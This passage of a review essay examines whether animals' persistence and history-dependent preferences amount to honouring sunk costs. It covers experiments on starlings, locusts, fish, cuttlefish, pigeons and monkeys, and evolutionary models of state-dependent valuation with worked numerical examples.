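The pigeon experiments that Zentall reviews are closer to this design, because the experimenters decided how many pecks a bird made before it could switch. In the rodent studies in this dispute, the animals themselves determined how long they stayed. Later work has kept that approach. In *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* (2025), mice on a two-zone task again became more likely to stay as they spent more time in the wait zone, but time in the offer zone had no such effect. The effect emerged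 only when the range of offers grew from 1–15 seconds to 1–30 seconds. This is consistent with a bias that appears after bad deals, but also with attrition, because short offers give mice little reason to leave.

The same experiment used a virus to introduce an RNA molecule, LINC00473, into the front part of the mice's brains. The effect of time already spent became stronger in treated females and weaker in treated males. Such an intervention can show that the brain region influences the pattern. But the treatment may have changed how much the animals' motivation fluctuated or how readily they quit, and either change would also alter attrition.

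## Experiments that alter an animal's internal state

Persistence could be forward-looking if working for food leaves an animal hungrier. Experimenters can test this explanation because they control how much an animal eats and how hard it works.

### Why food can be worth more after effort

Suppose an animal's prospects of surviving and breeding improve with its energy reserves, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. A simple curve with this shape makes value equal to the square root of reserves. To an animal with reserves R, a meal of 5 units is then worth

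√(R + 5) − √R

At reserves of 4, the meal adds √9 − √4 = 1.00. At reserves of 16, it adds √21 − √16, or about 0.58.

Effort lowers reserves. If a bird with 16 units uses 7 of them flying to a feeder, it arrives with 9, and the meal now adds √14 − √9, or about 0.74. Suppose that eating there exposes the bird to a hawk, and that this danger subtracts 0.65 on the same scale. The bird should eat, although it should have refused the same meal if offered it before the flight, when the meal would have added only √21 − √16, or about 0.58. An observer who knew nothing about reserves might conclude that the bird ate because of the effort it had already made.

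However, hunger can't justify every case of persistence. Pattison and colleagues' pigeons sometimes finished a task that needed 20 more pecks when another key needed only 15. Both keys led to food, so hunger made both more attractive, and the longer task left the bird with slightly less energy. If the meals are equal and larger energy reserves are always better for the bird, no level of hunger makes the extra 5 pecks worthwhile. Hunger can justify persistence only when the options differ in how much food they provide, when they provide it, or how dangerous it is to get.

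### Decoy effects that depended on food intake

A decoy is an inferior option that changes an agent's choice between two better ones. An agent with a consistent ranking shouldn't respond to a decoy, but biologists had reported such responses in several species. Animals have to learn about a decoy by sampling it, which means eating food. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested whether this extra food could explain the responses.

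European starlings pecked colored keys for food. One key gave 5 units after 10 seconds and another gave 2 units after 4 seconds, so both gave half a unit per second of delay. The decoy gave half as much per second, with 5 units after 20 seconds in one treatment and 1 unit after 4 seconds in the other. Because a minute passed between feeding opportunities, birds with the 5-unit decoy ate considerably more over a session.

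In the first experiment, ten birds received free food instead of decoys, in amounts that matched what each decoy would have supplied. They preferred the 5-unit key over the 2-unit key more strongly when they had received less free food. Changing food intake alone was therefore enough to change their preference.

The second experiment used real decoys and two groups of six birds. In the group that ate whatever the decoys supplied, preference for the 5-unit key again tended to be stronger under the poorer decoy, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). These birds also appeared to break a basic rule of consistent choice, that adding an option should never increase an existing option's share of choices. They chose the 2-unit key in a larger share of three-way choices under the richer decoy than of two-way choices under the poorer one.

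For the other group, Schuck-Paim and colleagues added food so that both treatments supplied the same amount. The difference between treatments disappeared, and so did the apparent violations. Neither group broke the rule when choices were compared within a single treatment, where the decoy was present in some choices and absent in others but the birds' intake was the same.

The square-root curve may explain why hunger strengthened the preference for the larger meal. Ignoring delay, eating 5 units rather than 2 adds 0.55 at reserves of 4 but only 0.34 at reserves of 16, so a hungry bird loses more by taking the smaller meal. A perfect maximizer would take the better option every time in either state, and the starlings didn't. Schuck-Paim and colleagues account for this by assuming that animals make a mistake less often when the loss from it is larger. The birds were therefore coherent only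 in the loose sense that their preferences were stronger when more was at stake.

Each group had only six birds, so the failure to find an effect after extra feeding is weaker evidence than the positive result without decoys. Schuck-Paim and colleagues first measured the direction of hunger's effect without decoys, then used it to predict the results with decoys. This order strengthens the study because hunger has shifted animals toward smaller, sooner rewards in some studies and toward larger, later ones in others, so a researcher who could choose the direction afterward could explain either outcome.

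Schuck-Paim and colleagues were less able to test their account of other people's experiments. In Waite's 2001 study, gray jays with different earlier experiences differed in how willing they were to go deep into a tube for three raisins instead of taking one nearer the entrance. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that birds in the more cautious group had already collected about 62 raisins each, and those in the bolder group about 25. Hunger could explain the difference, but nobody had tested this by equalizing the birds' stores. They also say they don't expect internal state to explain every reported inconsistency.

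The starling experiments don't settle whether a bird's preference came from its present reserves or from values it had learned earlier. Each bird learned about the keys and chose between them during the same sessions, so a bird that was hungry when it chose had also been hungry when it learned. One result favors present reserves. In the group without extra feeding, preference for the larger meal grew faster within a session under the poorer decoy, as the difference in total food eaten was building up. Separating the two explanations properly requires training an animal in one state and testing it in another.

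### Preferences for food linked to past effort or hunger

Kacelnik and Marsh reported an experiment of this kind in *Cost can increase preference in starlings* (2002). In training, a starling made either 16 one-meter flights or 4, then pecked a key for food. The key's color depended on the number of flights, but the food was the same. In the test, both colors appeared together and the bird didn't have to fly for either. Most birds preferred the color that had followed 16 flights in training.

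Kacelnik and Marsh relate this result to the sunk-cost fallacy, but it differs from the case of the waiting rat. The rat has already spent time waiting for the pellet in front of it, whereas the starling at the test has done no work for either meal. The starling shows history-dependent valuation, because the value it places on a color depends partly on how much work that color used to require. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) observe in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* that the bird is choosing to get without effort what used to require more effort, so its choice does not show a preference for hard work.

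In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* (2004), Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik varied hunger instead of effort. Twelve wild-caught starlings encountered one colored key after going without food and another after eating. Both keys gave identical rewards, and each bird received the same number of rewarded trials with each key. When the two keys appeared together, the birds significantly preferred the one they had encountered when hungrier.

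Locusts behave similarly. Pompilio, Behmer and Kacelnik gave them peppermint-flavored grass when they were hungry and lemon-flavored grass when they were less hungry, according to *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006). The locusts later preferred peppermint. When the researchers swapped the treatments, the preference reversed, so it didn't come from a natural liking for peppermint.

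Aw and colleagues found the same pattern in a fish, the banded tetra. They trained 11 fish in a Y-shaped maze for an average of 65 trials, with one option available only when the fish were hungry and the other only when they were nearly full. Each fish then made 24 free choices. The fish favored the option they had learned about when hungry, whether they were hungry or full during the test.

Values stored during training can explain these preferences, but current reserves can't. At the test, the animal has one level of reserves, R, and either color leads to the same meal, so both are worth √(R + 5) − √R. Greater hunger raises both values by the same amount. But an animal that learned about one color at reserves of 4 and the other at 16 would remember gains of 1.00 and 0.58, and would choose the first color whatever its reserves at the test.

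Still, the animals in these four experiments lost nothing by their choices, because the meals were identical, and a forward-looking agent can use its past to break an exact tie. To show that stored values lead to bad choices, an experiment would have to make the option linked to hunger the worse one.

### When the preferred option is worse

In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005) trained starlings on two keys that gave the same food. The birds learned about one key after eating, and it always gave food after 10 seconds. They learned about the other when hungry, and its delay was 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment, which made it the worse option in all but the 10-second treatment.

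When the delays were equal, the birds strongly preferred the key they had met when hungry. That preference weakened as that key's delay grew, and the birds became indifferent when it reached 17.5 seconds, 7.5 seconds longer than the other key's delay. At delays in between, they still tended to choose it, even though this meant waiting longer for the same food.

The invented values give a similar answer. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe the ratio of food to delay as a strong predictor of preference. If a bird divides each remembered gain by its delay, it gets nearly equal values: 1.00/17.5 = 0.057 for the key it met when hungry and 0.58/10 = 0.058 for the other. They are this close only because of the reserves chosen for the example, but the arithmetic shows how a bird could respond correctly to delay and still choose the worse option.

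The loss is small, but it is still a loss by any standard that counts only food and time. If a minute passes between meals, as it did in Schuck-Paim's experiments, waiting 12.5 seconds instead of 10 lengthens each feeding cycle by about 3.6%.

Pompilio and Kacelnik report that the birds' knowledge of the delays was intact, which suggests that faulty memory did not cause this mistake. Kacelnik and colleagues conclude from the whole series of experiments that an animal gives an option a value when it meets that option on its own, and that a later choice merely expresses that value. This contradicts the view, common in research on people, that decision-makers construct preferences when they choose.

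*Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2013) describes a related experiment that removed differences in intake. The birds were trained with four symbols, always shown one at a time. Two symbols, with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, appeared in one context, and the other two, with delays of 10 and 20 seconds, appeared in another. The researchers adjusted the gaps between trials so that both contexts supplied food at the same rate.

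Seven birds then chose between the two 10-second symbols. In 69.7% of their choices, they picked the one that had been the better option in its context. To check the birds' memory, the researchers sometimes left a symbol lit for a minute without giving food and recorded when the birds pecked fastest. The pecking showed no difference in how long the birds expected to wait for food with each symbol, so they preferred one even though they had learned that the delays were equal.

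Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted this preference from trials in the same test sessions that showed only one symbol. Even then, a bird pecks sooner at a symbol it values more. The researchers drew random pairs of these response times, one for each symbol, and assumed the bird would choose the symbol with the shorter time. The simulation predicted a preference of 70.3%, very close to the real figure. For a choice between the 5-second symbol and the better 10-second one, it predicted that birds would take the slower option 37.9% of the time, but they took it only 19.8% of the time. Stored values can therefore be measured separately from the choices they are meant to explain, although the method isn't exact.

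Kacelnik and colleagues describe an earlier version of this experiment in which the better option in the poorer context had a delay of 14 seconds. Starlings were indifferent between it and the 10-second option from the richer context. When they had met both options in the same context, they preferred the shorter delay. The context in which an animal met an option can therefore offset a real disadvantage, even without hunger or effort.

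Cuttlefish normally prefer two shrimps to one. In *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, Kuo and Chiao (2020) first had them choose between one shrimp and none six times in a row, with a small reward for choosing the shrimp. The cuttlefish then chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Animals that ate six small shrimps without making any choices still preferred two, so eating alone did not cause the change. The experiment involved no sunk cost, but it shows that a learned value can override a visible difference in the amount of food.

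### Two models of how the past enters stored values

van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, propose a mechanism based on how hunger affects learning in the brain. They define motivation, m, as the difference between the reserves an animal needs and those it has. A small amount of food, r, then has a utility of about m × r. The animal keeps an estimate, V, of how much food an action brings, so it expects a utility of m × V. After each meal, it corrects V in proportion to motivation times the error in its prediction:

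change in V = α × m × (m × r − m × V) = α × m² × (r − V)

where α is the learning rate. Motivation enters twice, which makes hungry animals learn much faster. In their simulations, m is 2 for a hungry animal and 0.2 for one that is nearly full, so the hungry animal learns 100 times as fast.

With α at 0.1, an animal closes 40% of the gap between V and r on each trial when hungry, and 0.4% when nearly full. If V starts at zero, after 65 trials it has essentially reached r for the option met when hungry, but only about 23% of r for the other. During the test, the animal's current motivation multiplies both estimates equally, so it prefers the option it met when hungry, whichever state it is in. In this simple version, the preference comes from incomplete learning, and enough extra training would remove it.

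Van Swieten and Bogacz simulate the fish experiment with a more elaborate version of the model. It stores the benefits and drawbacks of eating in separate sets of connections in the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing actions. The simulated fish also favored the option they had learned about when hungry, in both test states. Van Swieten and Bogacz attribute the bias to the fish having learned about each option in only one state. A model trained on the same option in several states learns to estimate the option's value correctly in any of them.

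An experiment could test this by having an animal meet one color mostly when hungry and the other mostly when full, but each color sometimes in the opposite state. If the animal simply stores the average gain from each color, it should still prefer the one it met mostly when hungry. If van Swieten and Bogacz are right, the mixed experience should weaken or remove that preference.

La Camera and Richmond (2008), in *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules*, start from a result closer to the basic test for sunk costs. They combined data from 24 monkeys that held a bar and released it when a red dot turned green. A monkey had to do this correctly one, two, three or sometimes four times to earn a drop of liquid. A visual cue showed how many trials it had completed and how many remained. After an error, it had to repeat that trial.

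The monkeys made more errors when the reward was further away. They also responded to the work already done. On the next-to-last trial, 20 of the 24 monkeys made fewer errors in longer schedules, although the remaining work and reward were the same. The difference between two-trial and three-trial schedules was statistically significant in 12 monkeys.

A monkey that makes an error has to repeat the trial, so schedules don't drop out of the comparison as abandoned waits do in Restaurant Row. Slow changes in motivation could still cause a weaker form of sorting and produce part of the difference. A monkey on the second of three trials has just completed an unrewarded trial, so it is probably in a motivated period, while a monkey on the first of two may have just had a drink.

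The monkeys' errors also wasted time. When the cues were random, the monkeys made few errors on any trial, about as few as on rewarded trials with informative cues. A monkey seeking as much liquid as possible per hour would have done better to ignore the cues. La Camera and Richmond still caution against calling the behavior maladaptive, because the monkeys worked until they chose to stop and presumably got enough to drink.

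To explain the effect, they modify temporal difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects the value of each state by comparing it with the reward it receives and the value of the next state. Their rule adds a share of the previous state's value. The correction is proportional to

r + γV(next) + σV(previous) − V(current)

where γ is the weight on the next state and σ is the share carried forward from the previous one. If σ is zero, this is the standard rule, and equal distances from reward have equal values.

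For one monkey, the best fit was γ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3. With a reward of 1 and no errors, the standard rule gives any next-to-last trial a value of 0.4. The modified rule raises this to γ/(1 − γσ) = 0.45 in a two-trial schedule and γ/(1 − 2γσ) = 0.53 in a three-trial schedule. A higher value makes the monkey more likely to perform correctly.

This model has no term for cost. The monkey seems to give weight to its past work because some of the value of one step carries over to the next. Under the model, the final, rewarded trial has a value of 1.16 in a three-trial schedule and 1.00 when it is the only trial, so an animal that later chose between the two final cues should prefer the one that used to follow more work, as Kacelnik and Marsh's starlings did. But in a simple choice between two rewards, the carryover adds the same amount to both options and the preference does not change. An agent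 could therefore have this flaw and still pass many ordinary tests of choice.

### Contrast as a rival explanation

Zentall, in *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort*, reports that adults, children and pigeons prefer rewards that took more effort to get. He proposes that this comes from within-trial contrast, in which a reward seems better when what came just before it was worse. This explanation does not involve energy. One explanation for the preference in people is that they need to justify the effort to themselves, but Zentall doubts that this applies to pigeons.

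Suppose that food always brings a pigeon's mood to 0, and that its mood just before is −3 after many pecks and −1 after one. The food then improves its mood by 3 after many pecks and by 1 after one, so the pigeon learns a higher value for the color that follows many pecks. The reserves example has the same form, with energy in place of mood. But contrast should occur after anything unpleasant, including a dull delay, while the energy explanation applies only if the animal has used up reserves.

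Aw, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik tested starlings with rewards that had followed either different delays or different numbers of flights, in experiments that Kacelnik and colleagues summarize. The birds were indifferent between rewards that had followed different delays, but they preferred rewards that had taken more flights. This favors the energy account over a general form of contrast. It also makes stored need an unlikely explanation for the behavior of the mice in Restaurant Row, because they waited for their food.

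The energy account doesn't easily explain the starlings' choices between two equal delays that they had learned about in different contexts, because their food intake was the same in both. Vasconcelos and colleagues allow that the better option in a poor context may cause a kind of elation, and the worse option in a good context a kind of frustration. Contrast with the available alternatives therefore seems to matter, even if contrast with a preceding delay doesn't.

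The effect of effort itself is doubtful in pigeons. Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf failed to replicate it in 2007, and Zentall and Singer suggested that the birds in that study had needed more training. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli (2009), in *Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons*, then gave pigeons at least 60 extra sessions, using both the original procedure and one like the starling experiment. Neither procedure produced a significant preference for the color that followed more work. They concluded that pigeons don't reliably show the effect. The starling result may still be sound, since flying uses far more energy than pecking, but the pigeon evidence gives it little support.

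The effect of hunger is also less reliable in pigeons than in starlings. Fox and Kyonka (2014) found in *Choice and timing in pigeons under differing levels of food deprivation* that in the first test session the birds preferred the option they had met when hungry, but in the second they had no preference. When the researchers changed details of the training, the preference didn't appear at all.

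Fox and Kyonka found that the birds' choices tracked how quickly they had actually received food from each option during training. If food arrives only after a peck and a hungry bird pecks sooner, the option it meets when hungry delivers food sooner. A bird that later prefers that option is using its past as evidence about the future, as a forward-looking agent should. This could explain a preference between options with the same scheduled delay, but it is a poor explanation for why Pompilio and Kacelnik's starlings, which knew the delays, still tended to prefer an option that took several seconds longer.

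### Which choices internal state makes coherent

As with the waiting rats, every one of these animals would count as coherent if memory could change the value of food without limit. The table applies a stricter standard. Memory can justify a choice between equally good options, but if it leads the animal to give up food or time, there must be some independent evidence that the animal gains something in return.

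| Behavior | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Starlings' preferences shift with the decoy | Coherent given current state, apart from occasional mistakes |
| Starlings, locusts and fish prefer one of two identical meals because of past effort or hunger | Coherent only by counting memory |
| Starlings prefer one of two equal delays because of the context in which they learned about it | Coherent only by counting memory |
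| Starlings lean toward a longer delay for the same food because they met that option when hungry | Not made coherent |
| Cuttlefish choose one shrimp over two after earlier rewards for choosing one | Not made coherent |
| Monkeys make fewer errors after more completed trials, with the same work remaining | Not made coherent, unless changes in motivation explain it |

The starlings' choice of the longer delay matters most for the sunk-cost question because it is the clearest case here of past need leading an animal to accept a worse option. The stored-value account meets the earlier conditions for a useful appeal to internal state, because experimenters can set the animal's hunger during training, swap the treatments and predict new choices. But the account doesn't justify the choice, since a starling that waits 12.5 seconds instead of 10 gets the same food later, and the hunger that gave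 the color its value has passed.

Starlings might still enjoy food more when it comes with a color they first encountered while hungry, and that enjoyment could make up for the extra seconds. Response times can't confirm this, because a bird would peck quickly at the color whether it truly enjoyed it more or overvalued it by mistake. A better test would give the bird long experience of both options in the same state. If the preference is a mistake, it should fade as the bird learns what each color is worth to it now, while a real taste should last.

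## Evolutionary models of history-dependent choice

A starling that waits 12.5 seconds for food it could have had in 10 loses a little time. Whether natural selection should have removed this habit depends on how it affects starlings in the wild, where hunger, hard work and scarce food tend to occur together. Biologists and economists have built models of when animals that let the past affect their choices would leave more offspring than animals that don't.

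### Fitness and consistency

In economics, utility is whatever function an agent's choices maximize, so economists infer it from the choices. As Kacelnik and colleagues explain, biologists who study foraging instead list the actions open to an animal, estimate how each would affect its reproduction in a given environment, and predict that it will take the best one. If the prediction fails, they revise an assumption about the environment, the actions or the consequences.

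A bird that always preferred pebbles to seeds would have perfectly consistent preferences, but it would starve. Conversely, an animal's choices can look inconsistent and still help it survive. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* cites an argument by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio that animals sometimes try options that bring in less food for the moment, which lets them notice when the environment has changed. This sampling can make their choices look circular, like those of Yudkowsky's taxi passenger.

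*The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes a forager that knows of a site with plenty of food but a high risk of predation. The animal stays away while it is well fed, but it can go there if its reserves run low. This fallback lets it choose the safer and poorer of two other sites. If the dangerous site disappears, the animal has to carry more fat, and it may now do better at the riskier of the two. Its ranking of two sites therefore depends on a third that it hardly ever visits. In a single choice, that would violate the axioms of rational choice. But the axioms also apply to a choice among complete decision rules, each of which specifies what to do in every situation the animal might meet. An animal that follows the best complete rule is coherent at that level, even if two of its choices look inconsistent to an experimenter.

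Selection can even favor choices that reduce an individual's expected number of offspring. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), each animal nests either in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny weather, valley nests produce three young and plateau nests produce none, and in rain the reverse happens. The chance of sun is 75% in each generation, so an animal that always nests in the valley has 2.25 young on average, more than under any other rule. But rain floods every valley nest at once. In one simulation, a line of animals that always chose the valley grew from 10 to almost 16 million in 13 generations, and then the first rain wiped it out. The line that grows fastest in the long run chooses the valley at random 75% of the time, although its members average only about 1.9 young. If the weather struck each nest independently, a line that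 always chose the valley would grow fastest.

Brennan and Lo's model undermines the assumption that behavior which is worse for the individual must also be worse for its lineage, though the model is not about sunk costs.

### Rules that win on average

A gene that affects how an animal chooses affects thousands of choices over its life, and selection responds to their combined result. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several decision rules may perform well in the environment where they evolved but differ greatly in a new one, such as a laboratory. Selection cannot distinguish between two rules that produce the same behavior in every situation the species normally meets, even if one of them would do very badly in an experiment. Houston and colleagues also consider that researchers may have been wrong about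 what is optimal because they studied the decision in too simple a setting.

A rule can increase an animal's average food intake and still lose food in an experiment, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that after an animal has put a lot of work into a task, continuing yields 1 unit of food more than leaving in nine natural situations out of ten, and 4 units less in the tenth. Always continuing then yields an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 units more than always leaving. But an experimenter who studies only the tenth kind of situation will see the animal lose 4 units every time. An animal that could recognize the bad cases and leave would average 0.9 units more than one that always left, but this ability would spread only if it required less food than the extra 0.4 units it provided.

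Fawcett and colleagues argue that two features of natural environments explain many apparent errors. Conditions vary, and they tend to persist for a while, so the past is evidence about the future. Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a source that drops to 20% than bees that have only ever had 20%. This appears to violate path independence, the principle that a decision should depend only on what the agent knows about the present state of the world and itself. In a field of flowers, however, a recent drop can be evidence of how conditions are changing. The bees' response looks irrational in the laboratory because standard procedures break the link between past and future.

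This kind of explanation carries the same risk as inventing a rat's preferences to fit its choices, because a biologist can usually imagine some environment in which a given habit would be useful. Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask for models that predict where a bias should be strong. They expect larger biases in animals that rely on patchy, short-lived food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers. Researchers have found contrast effects like the honeybees' in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Differences in ecology or shared ancestry could explain that pattern. It would be unwise to extend it to sunk costs, because pigeons lack this contrast effect but readily persist in laboratory tasks.

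### A model of learning from hunger

Kacelnik and colleagues think that valuing a food by how hungry the animal was when it ate it in the past is probably adaptive in the wild, where food helps an animal most when the animal is hungry or food is scarce. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston modeled this idea mathematically in 2012. Halpern and Seeman describe the model in detail and then criticize it in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2018).

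Halpern and Seeman simulate an animal that must survive a winter of 500 time steps to breed in the summer. Its breeding success doesn't depend on what happened in winter, so its chance of survival can be used as a measure of fitness. The animal's reserves are a whole number of units from 0 to 10. It uses one unit at each step and dies if they run out. Conditions are either good or sparse, and the animal can't observe which. They have a 2% chance of switching at each step, so a spell lasts 50 steps on average.

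The animal can feed at a risky source or a safe one. Each visit gives it two independent chances to find a unit of food. At the risky source, each chance succeeds with probability 0.9 in good conditions and 0.4 in sparse ones. At the safe source, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The table shows the average change in reserves from one visit, after subtracting the unit the animal uses.

| Conditions | Risky source | Safe source |
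|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Sparse | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The animal can choose between the risky and safe sources in half of the steps. Only the risky source is available in a quarter of the steps, and only the safe one in the remaining quarter.

It keeps a learned value, V, for each source and chooses the source with the higher value. After a visit, it updates that source's value:

V_new = (1 − β)V_old + βw

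The learning rate β is 0.02, so the latest visit contributes 2% of the new value. The perceived reward, w, depends on how hungry the animal was:

w = u × exp(k(r − 5))

Here u is the number of units found and r is the animal's reserves. If k is zero, hunger has no effect and w equals u. If k is negative, food counts for more when reserves are low. McNamara and his colleagues found that the animal survived best with k at −0.2. One unit of food then counts as about 2.2 when reserves are at 1, 1 when they are at 5, and about 0.37 when they are at 10.

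A negative k helps because the two sources provide the same amount of food over the long run but affect survival very differently. Good and sparse spells are equally common, so the risky source averages (1.8 + 0.8)/2 = 1.3 units per visit and the safe source averages (1.4 + 1.2)/2 = 1.3. An animal that took a plain average over many spells would have no reason to prefer either. But in good conditions reserves soon approach the maximum, where extra food is useless, while in sparse conditions the wrong choice can be fatal.

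Low reserves are also a sign that conditions are sparse, so giving extra weight to food found in need gives extra weight to what happens in sparse conditions. Suppose reserves are usually 9 in good conditions and 3 in sparse ones. A unit of food then counts as 0.45 and 1.49, and the average perceived rewards are

risky: (0.45 × 1.8 + 1.49 × 0.8)/2 = 1.00

safe: (0.45 × 1.4 + 1.49 × 1.2)/2 = 1.21.

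The animal now leans toward the source that keeps it alive in hard times, without ever knowing what the conditions are.

The same rule would produce the preferences that experimenters found in starlings, locusts and fish. If an animal meets one color when its reserves are 3 and another when they are 9, and both bring the same food, it will come to value the first about three times as highly. In the wild, a source that seemed valuable when the animal was hungry has usually provided food in sparse conditions. In the laboratory, the animal was hungry because the experimenter had withheld food, so its hunger was not evidence about the source.

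The model concerns values that an animal learned earlier, so it doesn't explain why the time a mouse has already waited in Restaurant Row would make it stay.

### Simpler rules that survive better

Joseph Halpern and Lior Seeman compared the value-learning rule with three other strategies over 100,000 simulated winters. The first is an "oracle" that always knows the conditions, which no real animal could do, so its performance is an upper limit. The second chooses the safe source whenever it is available. The third is an automaton with two states, "safe" and "risky". It switches to the risky state after finding 2 units at the risky source and to the safe state after finding nothing there. Otherwise it stays in its current state. It can learn about the risky source even in the safe state, because in some steps no other source is available.

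The automaton works because payoffs from the risky source give information about whether conditions are good or sparse. A visit yields 2 units 81% of the time in good conditions and 16% in sparse ones, and nothing 1% of the time in good conditions and 36% in sparse ones.

The table shows how many animals survived the winter under the original settings and under a harder set. In the harder winter, the probabilities at the risky source fall to 0.8 and 0.3, the safe source has a probability of 0.55 in both conditions, and the animal can choose 90% of the time.

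| Strategy | Original settings | Harder settings |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about 91% | about 86% |
| Always safe | almost 91% | about 70% |
| Two-state automaton | over 85% | about 74% |
| Value learning, best k | just under 80% | about 5% |

With the original settings, an animal that chooses the safe source whenever it can does almost as well as one that knows the current conditions. In sparse spells it still has to use the risky source a quarter of the time, but it gains an average of 0.1 units per step, while an animal that chooses the risky source whenever it can loses 0.1. In good spells the first animal gains 0.5 units per step and the second gains 0.7. The extra 0.2 units matter little, because at 0.5 units per step even an almost empty animal fills up in about 20 steps, and anything it gains after that is wasted.

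Value learning fails because it is slow to respond when conditions turn sparse, so after a long good spell the animal keeps using the risky source for some time. The weighting for hunger can make this worse. At full reserves in good conditions, an average visit to the risky source has a perceived reward of 1.8 × 0.37 = 0.66. In sparse conditions, with reserves down to 3, the perceived reward is 0.8 × 1.49 = 1.19. The animal's estimate of the risky source can therefore rise even as it finds less food there. Its estimate of the safe source would rise further, but only if it visited that source. In the harder winter, an animal that sticks with the risky source through a sparse spell can exhaust full reserves in fewer than 30 steps, well within the average spell.

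These results refute the claim that the 2012 model, with its published settings, explains why animals value food by past hunger. McNamara and his co-authors found the best value of k within one family of rules, but two much simpler rules outside that family did better. For every 100 value learners that survive the original winter, about 114 animals that play safe would survive. Halpern and Seeman conclude that, with such a large advantage, the simpler rule would almost surely have evolved instead.

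Fawcett and colleagues, who include all three of the model's creators, apply the same standard to other people's models. They criticize a model by Waksberg and co-workers, in which irregular choice outcompeted rational behavior, because it compared only a limited set of rules that excluded the optimal one.

Halpern and Seeman leave open whether value learning might do better than the simpler rules in a more complicated environment, but say that such an environment should be demonstrated. One candidate is an environment where the animal doesn't know in advance which source is safe, since both simpler rules need that knowledge and value learning doesn't. Halpern and Seeman reply that evolution can supply it if the sources keep their roles for long enough. If the roles do change, they suggest, an animal could detect this by checking its last 10 or 15 results. They report no simulation of this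 check, so we don't know how well it would perform or what resources it would need. Their simple rules also don't explain the animals' behavior, because neither would lead a starling to prefer, of two identical meals, the one it had met when hungry.

They suggest that animals may combine both approaches, using value learning in unfamiliar situations and a simpler rule once conditions are stable. They cite a 2016 personal communication from Kacelnik that the preference for food encountered in hard times is short-lived, and that animals begin to switch to the better source once they have experienced both in the same state. If this holds generally, the starlings' preference for a longer delay is an error that experience corrects rather than a lasting taste for food linked to past hunger. But a personal communication is weak evidence without the underlying data.

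McNamara, Trimmer and Houston do not appear to have published a direct reply, although Halpern and Seeman thank Trimmer for comments on their paper. The closest work to a reply is a later model by a group that includes Houston and McNamara, *Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018). In this model, an animal decides how intensively to search for food while good and bad conditions alternate. Searching harder finds more food but exposes the animal to predators. One kind of animal uses Bayes's rule to estimate the conditions from everything it has found. Another responds only to its current reserves, which tend to rise in good conditions and fall in bad ones.

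Animals that based their choices only on their reserves survived almost as well as those with full learning. Over a winter of about 100 days, the gap was less than 1 percentage point in most settings and 0.04 points with the standard ones. Full learning had a clear advantage only when the food supply changed strongly and fairly often.

This supports one premise of the 2012 model, that an animal's reserves are a good record of recent conditions, but not the learning rule, because these animals store no value for any particular source. Two animals with equal reserves behave identically, whatever their histories, so this strategy is path-independent.

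### Effort spent defending property

In another group of models, which is based on effort, the bias helps animals in conflicts. Eswaran and Neary's (2013) working paper, *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs*, models a producer that has worked to obtain something valuable, such as a hunted deer, and a rival that may then try to take some of it. Each gets a share equal to its fraction of the total effort they put into the contest. A unit of effort always reduces fitness by one unit, but evolution can make this loss feel smaller or larger. The animal acts as if a unit of effort reduced its fitness by γ₁ when it is the producer and by γ₂ when it is the rival.

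If each does what seems best to it, the producer keeps a share of

γ₂ / (γ₁ + γ₂).

If the output is worth 100 units and both animals judge the cost correctly (γ₁ = γ₂ = 1), each spends 25 units of effort, takes half the output and gains 25 overall. With invented values of 0.8 for the producer and 1.3 for the rival, the producer spends about 29 units, keeps 62 and gains about 32, while the rival spends about 18, takes 38 and gains about 20.

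The producer's benefit is clear, but selection also has to make rivals hold back. In the model, selection favors restraint because a producer that expects to keep more will produce more, so a restrained rival takes a smaller share of a larger output. Eswaran and Neary prove that, in any equilibrium of the kind they study, γ₁ is below 1 and γ₂ is above 1. The producer therefore puts more effort into defending its output than the true cost of that effort would justify. They regard this as a concern for sunk costs and find it consistent with research on how animals defend territories.

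The model's bias, however, depends on an animal's role, not on how much it has invested. A producer that worked for an hour and one that worked for a day have the same γ₁. A role-based bias could explain why owners fight harder than intruders, but it doesn't explain why a digger wasp fights longer when she has brought more of the katydids herself. Eswaran and Neary compare their result to the endowment effect, in which people value things more because they own them.

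The model also assumes that each animal can perceive the other's disposition. A producer must respond to its rival's restraint while it is working, before the two have met. If producers instead prepare for a typical rival, one rival's restraint no longer increases output, and the same equations return γ₁ and γ₂ to exactly 1. The formula for output also needs correcting, because it multiplies the logarithm of the producer's effort by a number below 1, which gives a negative output at the level of effort the model predicts. The proof requires only that output be positive and rise with effort at a diminishing rate, but the paper's numerical results can't come from the formula as printed.

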